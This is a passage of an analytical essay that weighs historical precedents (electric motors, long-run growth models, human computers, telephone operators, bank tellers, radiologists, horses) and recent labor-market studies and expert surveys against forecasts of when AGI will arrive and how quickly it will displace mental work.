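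The electric motor is the standard example of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David described its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By the early 1920s they supplied slightly more than half, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only then.

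Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) explains that owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the whole factory to suit the flow of materials. Many already had working steam-powered factories, so they had little reason to rebuild at once.

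In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries to estimate how long after its invention each technology came into use in each country. The average lag was 45 years, but it was shorter for newer technologies and varied widely between countries. The average includes poor countries, which tended to adopt later. But it measures only the time until a country began using a technology, and widespread use took longer.

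A technology's early effects can also be misleading. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* recounts that railroads first increased the number of horses in the United States, because goods and passengers still had to get from the station to farms and houses. Someone in 1860 who predicted the future of horses from their growing numbers would have been badly wrong.

Some of this delay occurred because early engines and motors were weak, inefficient or unreliable, and engineers spent decades improving them. An AI that met the definition of AGI would already be able to do the work. It could also use the software and forms that firms designed for human accountants, whereas a motor could not make full use of a factory designed for steam. Both differences are reasons to expect AGI to spread faster than electric motors did. But accounting firms would still have to decide who is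 responsible for mistakes, and regulators and clients would have to accept that decision.

### Economic growth over thousands of years

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, fitted curves to estimates of world output covering two million years. Hanson found three periods, which he called modes, each with its own steady growth rate. While people lived by hunting, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 909 years, making growth roughly 250 times faster, and industry cut it to about 6.3 years, making growth roughly 140 times faster again. Hanson wrote that this pattern weakly suggested another mode within a century, in which output might double in days.

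David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, used a single accelerating curve instead of separate periods. In its simplest form, if Y is world output, the growth rate is

g = aY^B,

where a and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential, with the same percentage increase every year. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas, and output reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years. With B at one half and current growth at 3% a year, that takes 67 years. Roodman estimated B at a little over one half, and his full model, which adds random variation, put the median date of infinite output at 2047. He did not mean this literally, since infinite output is impossible, but took it as a sign that the world economy might be unstable in the long run.

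Both models rely on weak data for the distant past, when nobody measured world output. Hanson's early figures came from the economist Bradford DeLong, who had inferred income per person partly from population growth, using a theory of how the two are related. Any pattern in those figures may come partly from that theory. Hanson's pattern also rests on only two transitions. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient population figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. He thought that slow growth followed by one industrial break fitted about as well.

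Recent growth also falls below Roodman's curve. By the simple formula, reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 7% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. World growth was fastest in the decades after the Second World War and has since slowed.

Economists also doubt that models built on past growth can describe much faster growth. One contributor to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* points out that ten years of 20% growth in income per person would equal about 90 years of growth at the twentieth-century rate. Models have to simplify the economy, and simplifications that are harmless at 2% growth may matter a great deal at 20%.

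The long-run record is therefore weak evidence that explosive growth is approaching. But it is also a poor basis for assuming that growth will stay near its recent rate, because the industrial era broke sharply from the thousands of years before it.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest modern argument from precedent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who deny that AI extinction has any usable reference class. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow process as earlier technologies, and that people can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

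They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and the adaptation of organizations, which makes four stages. The accountant's case shows what each stage might involve.

| Stage | In the accountant's case | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
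| Methods | Researchers develop a model that understands accounts | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
| Products | A software company builds a bookkeeping tool on the model | The tool must work reliably on messy records |
| Early adoption | Individual accountants start using the tool | People need time to learn it and to find out where it is safe |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganize, and rules on liability change | Many people and institutions must agree |

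The gap between the first two stages helps explain why test results can mislead. A model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. A tool that gets most cases right may also be of little use if nobody knows which ones it will get wrong.

Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has used up much of what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her piece with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two resulting delays: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes. Self-driving cars took decades partly for these reasons. Diffusion can therefore affect when AGI arrives as well as what happens afterward.

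AI can master some tasks much faster than others. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a chess program. After about twenty years of development, Waymo's cars still could not drive on freeways or in snow when the essay appeared, while AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Chess has exact rules and an immediate result. Some of an accountant's work is similar, such as checking that two sets of figures agree. Advising an owner whether to sell the business is much more like driving, because the results come late and mistakes have serious consequences.

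Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions about AI's abilities, including that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions may be right, but the slow spread of earlier technologies, such as electric motors, is not evidence for them. Even if they are right, AGI as usually defined could still exist, because it only has to match people.

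### How the argument has changed since 2025

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated their thesis and answered critics. One was Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander considers whether AI will rapidly improve itself a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this, and that improving a system's design would not remove obstacles outside it, such as regulation. In a footnote they granted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

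By 2026 that condition had moved into the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improvement as one way it might happen. He took that possibility seriously but still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called advanced AI transformative and said human and organizational change would limit its effects more than progress in capabilities would.

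In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument, since American unemployment was below 5% and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. He rejects the safety half because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, agree that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change. To address misuse, they rely on a separate argument about strengthening society's defenses.

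Other critics dispute the choice of reference class. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. The objection is sound on this point, because a machine that will eventually do all mental work could spread for years at the same rate as one that will only ever do part of it.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it has the full human range. This pseudonymous blogger thinks it will, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train a model on the recordings. In his view, the burden of proof has passed to those who say AI can't do some particular thing. The proposed method makes his view plausible, but it doesn't settle how long the collection would take, or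 whether recordings capture enough of what a good accountant knows.

### Users, working hours and prices

AI has reached people quickly. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. Comin and Hobijn's figure of 45 years seems irrelevant to a product that so many people can open on phones they already own.

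Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion should be judged by how long people use AI and for what, rather than by access. According to their guide, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how intensively people use AI now.

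In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also play down the famous chart of ChatGPT gaining its first 100 million users in about two months. They write that many were curious early adopters, and that growth slowed so much that the total was only about 200 million a year later. Their criticism was fair, but it would have been a poor basis for a forecast, given the growth that followed.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told other historians that people's adoption of generative AI was normal to the point of being boring. Hanson expects AI to spread slowly, even though his growth modes allow for an economy that doubles in days. The economist Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to have faster effects because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands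 for general-purpose technology, that getting economic value from AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried have found it hard.

The price of AI has fallen faster than the history of electricity would suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that costs a thousand times too much to replace an accountant would become affordable in about 2.7 years. This weakens any argument that AGI will exist for decades before it is cheap enough to use. But the estimate covers only the cost of running a model on a test, not the costs of connecting it to a client's records or paying someone to check its work, which may fall much more slowly.

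Even very cheap mental work might have limited economic effects if other work stayed expensive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of AI that makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. Suppose half of all workers write and half build, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. About 1% of workers could then do all the writing while the other 99% build, so total output would only double. AGI could therefore be in wide use while the economy still grew fairly slowly, because physical work had become the bottleneck.

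### Which history applies

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreement about AI's future is mostly about how history works and much less about the technology. They compare the writings of "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with those of skeptics. Three questions divide the groups: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how long a period forecasters should consider, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

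The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis start from much of the same data but disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating. Both think each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. Kurzweil thinks new technologies take over as old ones level off, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that people today are near its middle. An accelerating curve and an S-curve look much alike until the S-curve begins to flatten, so past data can't easily show who is right. Modis's method has also failed on an easier problem. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

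Economists who study the past few decades reach more pessimistic conclusions than people who study millennia. Fisher and Severini cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the last. This recent history gives reason to expect AI progress to become harder, while the longer history behind Hanson's growth modes gives reason to expect another jump to faster growth.

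Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that anyone who thinks AGI is near must assume continued exponential progress and a historical process that stays much the same over the long term. A forecast of AGI by 2030 requires only a few more years of progress at roughly the recent rate, and it can be checked against tests of what AI can do. Their criticism applies better to forecasts several decades ahead and to predictions about society as a whole, which depend mostly on the choice of historical pattern.

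### What slow diffusion leaves open

The history of earlier technologies gives good reason to expect a delay between the first AGI and its use throughout the economy. If a company built AGI in 2028 and it spread as slowly as electric motors did in factories, then in the late 2060s people might still be doing about half of the mental work AGI could do. Cheaper computing and existing internet connections could make the delay much shorter, but passing new laws and reorganizing firms would still take time.

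The same record is much weaker evidence of when the first AGI will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about their own argument. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some readers accepted the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange and added that, for the same reason, a breakthrough the next day should not count against them.

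Slow adoption could still delay AGI itself if developers need experience from real workplaces to teach AI the remaining skills, or if disappointing sales leave them without money for research. Workplace experience would matter less if AI could learn most of those skills from simulations and tasks with checkable answers, and weak sales would matter less if investors were willing to wait. We can't infer from forty years of factory electrification which of these conditions will hold, or whether a company is more likely to build AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

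## Mental work that machines have already taken over

Steamships and electric motors did physical work, but the argument from precedent is about mental work. Machines have taken over parts of that too, including a few whole occupations. What happened to the people in those occupations is also the main evidence for the reassuring lesson that displaced workers find something else to do.

### Human computers

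Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. The historian David Alan Grier traces the occupation to eighteenth-century astronomers who shared the arithmetic needed to predict the return of Halley's comet (*When Computers Were Human*, 2005). In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the labor much further. A few mathematicians chose the formulas for his tables, a second group turned them into instructions, and several dozen computers, some of them unemployed hairdressers, only added and subtracted. In 1938 an American relief program opened a similar office in New York, which at its height employed about 450 people, most with little mathematical training.

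ENIAC, an early electronic computer, went into use at the end of 1945. It was designed to calculate the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. In 30 seconds, it could calculate a path that took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours.

Even so, the occupation took about another 25 years to disappear. The aeronautics laboratory at Langley, Virginia, later part of NASA, hired its first five women computers in 1935. In 1962, before orbiting the Earth, the astronaut John Glenn still wanted one of their successors, Katherine Johnson, to check the electronic computer's figures on a desk calculator.

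Some human computers went on to run the new machines. ENIAC's first six programmers had all been human computers. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led Langley's segregated group of black women computers, became a FORTRAN programmer. But historians tend to write about the people who did well, and nobody seems to have traced what became of the rest.

### Telephone operators

The evidence about telephone operators is much better, because census takers recorded them by the thousand. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, but the telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators on a large scale only around 1920. By 1940 it had mechanized more than half of the American network, and it closed its last manual exchanges in the late 1970s.

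Because AT&T converted cities at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare changes in young women's employment after a city's conversion with changes over the same years in cities that still had operators. A national event such as the Great Depression would affect both groups, so most of its influence cancels out. The remaining difference measures the effect of automation, provided that AT&T didn't choose its dates according to young women's job prospects in each city.

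Automatic telephone switching eliminated most operator jobs, but young women who reached working age afterward were about as likely to be employed as those who had come before them. Growth in clerical jobs and less skilled service jobs, including some new kinds of work, made up for the loss.

The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after automation, they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to link these women across censuses, because many had changed their surnames when they married.

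Feigenbaum and Gross concluded in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a brief based on an earlier version of the study, that local economies can adjust to such a shock fairly quickly, and that people in the 1920s and 1930s had been wrong to fear that opportunities for the young were gone for good. Their evidence supports this for the telephone switch, a machine that did one job. Young women could move into typing letters or serving lunch because the switch couldn't do that work.

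### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs after machines could do their work. The economist James Bessen describes their case in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Cash machines arrived in America in 1969 and became common in the 1990s. The average city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of city branches rose by 43%.

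Together, those figures imply that the number of city tellers fell by only about 7%, since 13/20 × 1.43 is 0.93. According to the economist David Autor, the number nationwide rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and solving customers' problems.

Teller employment later fell as customers started banking on their phones and banks closed branches. By the early 2020s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010. Yet in 2010, after forty years of cash machines, an observer could have concluded that automation did tellers no harm.

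What happened to tellers follows from simple arithmetic:

employment = amount produced × labor needed per unit.

Cash machines cut the labor needed per branch by 35%, and growth in the number of branches nearly made up for it. Demand can offset even larger labor savings. Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labor needed per yard of cloth, but the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. If a machine needs no human help, however, no increase in demand will bring the jobs back.

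Occupations have rarely been automated completely. Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Many accountants might therefore keep their jobs if AI did 98% of their work, but they would not if it did all of it.

### Work that follows rules

Computing, connecting calls and handing out cash have something in common, which three economists turned into a theory. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that a programmer can write out as explicit rules. In non-routine mental tasks, computers make people more productive. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave these examples:

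| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck |

Their model of production is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β,

where Q is output, R is routine labor, C is the routine work done by computers, N is non-routine labor, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, an employer can swap one for the other and will use whichever is cheaper. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work must fall with them. N is multiplied by the rest, so every increase in computing makes an hour of non-routine work more valuable. In an accounting firm, cheap software pushes down pay for adding up columns and raises the value of good advice.

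To test this, they combined government descriptions of occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onward, Americans did less routine mental work and more analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The model accounted for about 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The link between computer adoption and the shift in work is only a correlation, but the theory fits the older cases well, including de Prony's reduction of computing to adding and subtracting 150 years before ENIAC.

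The boundary between the two kinds of task depended on how people programmed computers. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. An experienced doctor may recognize a disease without being able to list the steps, so a programmer can't write them down. Machine learning avoids this problem because nobody has to state the rule. Developers show a system many examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers match.

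AI can now do parts of several tasks that the 2003 paper classed as non-routine, including diagnosis, legal writing and driving. Official statisticians have adjusted their definitions too. The Statistics Canada study *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (2026) uses "automation" only for machines that do simple, routine tasks and defines AI as technology for complex, non-routine mental tasks.

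AI that learns from examples is still limited, because developers need either plenty of examples or a reliable way to score the results. There are millions of tax returns to learn from, but far fewer records of owners deciding whether to sell a family business and how those decisions turned out. Older software was limited to tasks that people could write explicit rules for, so workers whom computers displaced before about 2010 could often retrain for work that nobody knew how to program. Their success is weaker evidence that workers could do the same when machines don't need explicit rules.

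### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His reason was that AI could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees.

AI did become useful at reading scans. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as was normal. In the other, AI estimated the risk first, and most scans then needed only one radiologist. The AI group required 44% less reading work, and radiologists found about six cancers per thousand women in that group, compared with five in the other. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology,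 most of which dealt with one or a few findings.

Employment rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programs had offered a record 1,208 training places that year, that vacancies were at an all-time high, and that average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed the chance to qualify in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

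One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI halved the reading time, each radiologist would save 18% of the working day. If the number of scans then grew by 22%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before, and an aging population can cause that much growth in a few years. Rules on who may sign a report and who pays when it is wrong also kept a doctor involved.

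Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. His forecast made a claim about what AI would be able to do and assumed that radiologists would lose their jobs as a result. The assumption failed more clearly than the claim. Forecasters of AGI should be wary of the same assumption, especially when they give dates for job losses. But radiologists kept their jobs largely because the software did only one part of their work, whereas AGI by definition would also do the consulting and explaining, so their continued employment is poor evidence about when AGI will exist.

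### Horses

Unlike horses, workers have always had other tasks to move to. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that human labor would become less and less important in production, just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses on farms. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing through a century of steam power, reaching about 26 million around 1915, but fell to about 3 million by 1960.

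The replacement of horses by engines is the closest precedent for a whole class of labor becoming uneconomic. Horses could do little besides pull and carry, so once engines could do both more cheaply, there was no other work for them. People could also do mental work, and they moved toward it when machines took over much of the physical work. Leontief's worry that people could lose their work as horses did applies if machines take over mental work as well.

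Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI can prepare 20 tax returns or give five consultations with an hour of computing, while an accountant can do one of either in an hour. The AI is better at both. But for each consultation, the AI gives up four returns it could have prepared, while the accountant gives up only one. As long as computing is limited, it is best for the AI to prepare returns and the accountant to advise.

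This gives the accountant something to do but does not guarantee a living wage. A client will pay no more for the accountant's consultation than for the AI's, which takes a fifth of an hour of computing. If other users have bid the price of computing up to $500 an hour, the accountant can charge up to $100. If computing costs $5 an hour, the limit is $1. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) makes the same observation about horses. There was always some wage at which they could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

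The disagreement is therefore largely about how scarce computing will be. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs because there will always be too few computers to run AI for every valuable use. Matthew Barnett replied for Epoch AI in 2025 that companies can keep adding computers, and that so much additional labor could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Smith's argument depends on computing staying expensive compared with human labor. So far the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, which favors Barnett's argument, though the price of AI depends on demand as well as the cost of running it.

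Other replies stress the differences between people and horses. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out that people can own machines and vote for a share of the proceeds, and that they often want other people to provide a service. Owning machines or voting would protect incomes but not jobs. The preference for human service could protect some jobs, perhaps including that of an accountant whose client wants a person to talk to.

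### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI's effect on employment so far. It uses American payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other firms. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million employees. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could do the tasks involved.

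They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, by contrast, fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

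Firms had mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them, a kind of displacement that affects people who never held the jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

To test whether something other than AI might explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, holding other characteristics constant. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records going back to 2018.

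| Held constant | Employment gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three of these | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains little, but education explains half. With all three held constant, the gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero by the usual statistical standard. This is hard to interpret, because holding education constant corrects an error if firms had some other reason to stop hiring graduates, but removes part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

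There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

The best evidence that AI may have contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. In occupations where they tend to collaborate, it did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose somewhat. Higher interest rates or a general shortage of graduate jobs wouldn't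 obviously produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the idea that AI replaces written-down knowledge more easily than experience. For example, a firm might need fewer trainee accountants to check figures but still value the partner who knows the clients.

### France, Canada and other countries

French records show a similar fall in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

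However, contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not clearly different from that at other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm needs fewer new hires to keep the same number of staff, whether or not it uses AI. Journal du Net covered the study under the headline *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), or "Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI". This goes too far, since the study found fewer hires and fewer departures but no visible drop in the number of people at work.

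Earlier French research found that adopting AI could increase employment. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, compared firms before and after they adopted AI with firms that had not. Employment and sales grew at the adopters, though jobs shrank where firms used AI for administrative processes. The result can't be extended to the whole economy, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and adopters may take sales from competitors that then cut jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that researchers could not yet determine the total effect, partly because firms still made only modest use of AI.

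A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause.

Two other Canadian studies support this. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the trouble was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers hold the office jobs most exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population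 change and trade tensions with the United States. A weak economy can hide an effect of AI as easily as imitate one. The Bank of Canada also saw no broad change in the labor market, but it thought the most exposed occupations might be harder to enter than in 2019.

According to *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Örebro University in Sweden, the overall fall in job advertisements was due mainly to a weaker economy, but employers in AI-related fields were favoring older workers. In Ireland, a government report covered in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* also found changes in hiring but little displacement of existing staff. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, cites similar declines in the United States and Britain that began in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so AI is very unlikely to have caused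 the earliest part of these declines.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though by an uncertain amount. None shows AI replacing mental workers in general. They also can't show how close AI is to doing so, since employment depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

### What productivity figures would show

If machines were replacing large numbers of office workers, the economy should produce more for each hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year. That is close to the average since the Second World War and above the roughly 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

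The figure can't show how much AI contributed, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, when employment shifts toward more productive industries, or when sales recover faster than hiring. AI's contribution might be too small to see. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these percentages gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson expects much more, and Fortune (2026) reports that he and Acemoglu have argued about it in public for months.

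Productivity growth of 2.1% does help rule out very large effects. Suppose office work accounts for a third of output, and AI let firms produce the same results with 10% less of that work each year. That alone would raise productivity by more than three percentage points a year, so total growth could be 2.1% only if productivity were falling in the rest of the economy. Machines were therefore almost certainly not displacing mental work on that scale in 2026. Like the employment figures, this one measures only how firms use AI.

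### What the precedents are precedents for

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that no machine has ever taken over human mental work in general. The premise needs the words "in general" because machines have already taken over calculation and the connecting of telephone calls almost completely, and much of a bank teller's job. So it is a mistake to doubt that AI will take over an accountant's bookkeeping on the grounds that machines don't do that kind of work.

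The premise is true with that wording, because no machine has been able to do both the displaced workers' old jobs and the jobs they moved to. But ENIAC, telephone switches and cash machines were designed to calculate shell paths, connect calls and dispense cash, so they were not failed attempts to do all mental work. Adding them to the years in which AI researchers tried and failed to build AGI would make the record of failure look longer than it is.

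Like the spread of electric motors, the older cases are better evidence about what happens once a machine can do a job than about when such a machine will exist. People kept working as human computers for about 25 years after ENIAC, and AT&T still employed operators at manual exchanges more than 80 years after Strowger's patent. A skeptic can reasonably cite those delays against a forecast that most accountants will be out of work by 2030.

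## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

We can learn little from past automation about when AGI will arrive, so many people ask AI researchers and professional forecasters. Their answers range from the late 2020s to the twenty-second century. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group looked up everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. It found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied. The 2016 survey and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on only two of those venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

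| Round | Researchers who replied | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about either tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL). The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is inherently an advantage.

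The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger pool of researchers doesn't seem to explain the change, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held much the same opinions as the other respondents. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same two periods. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average.

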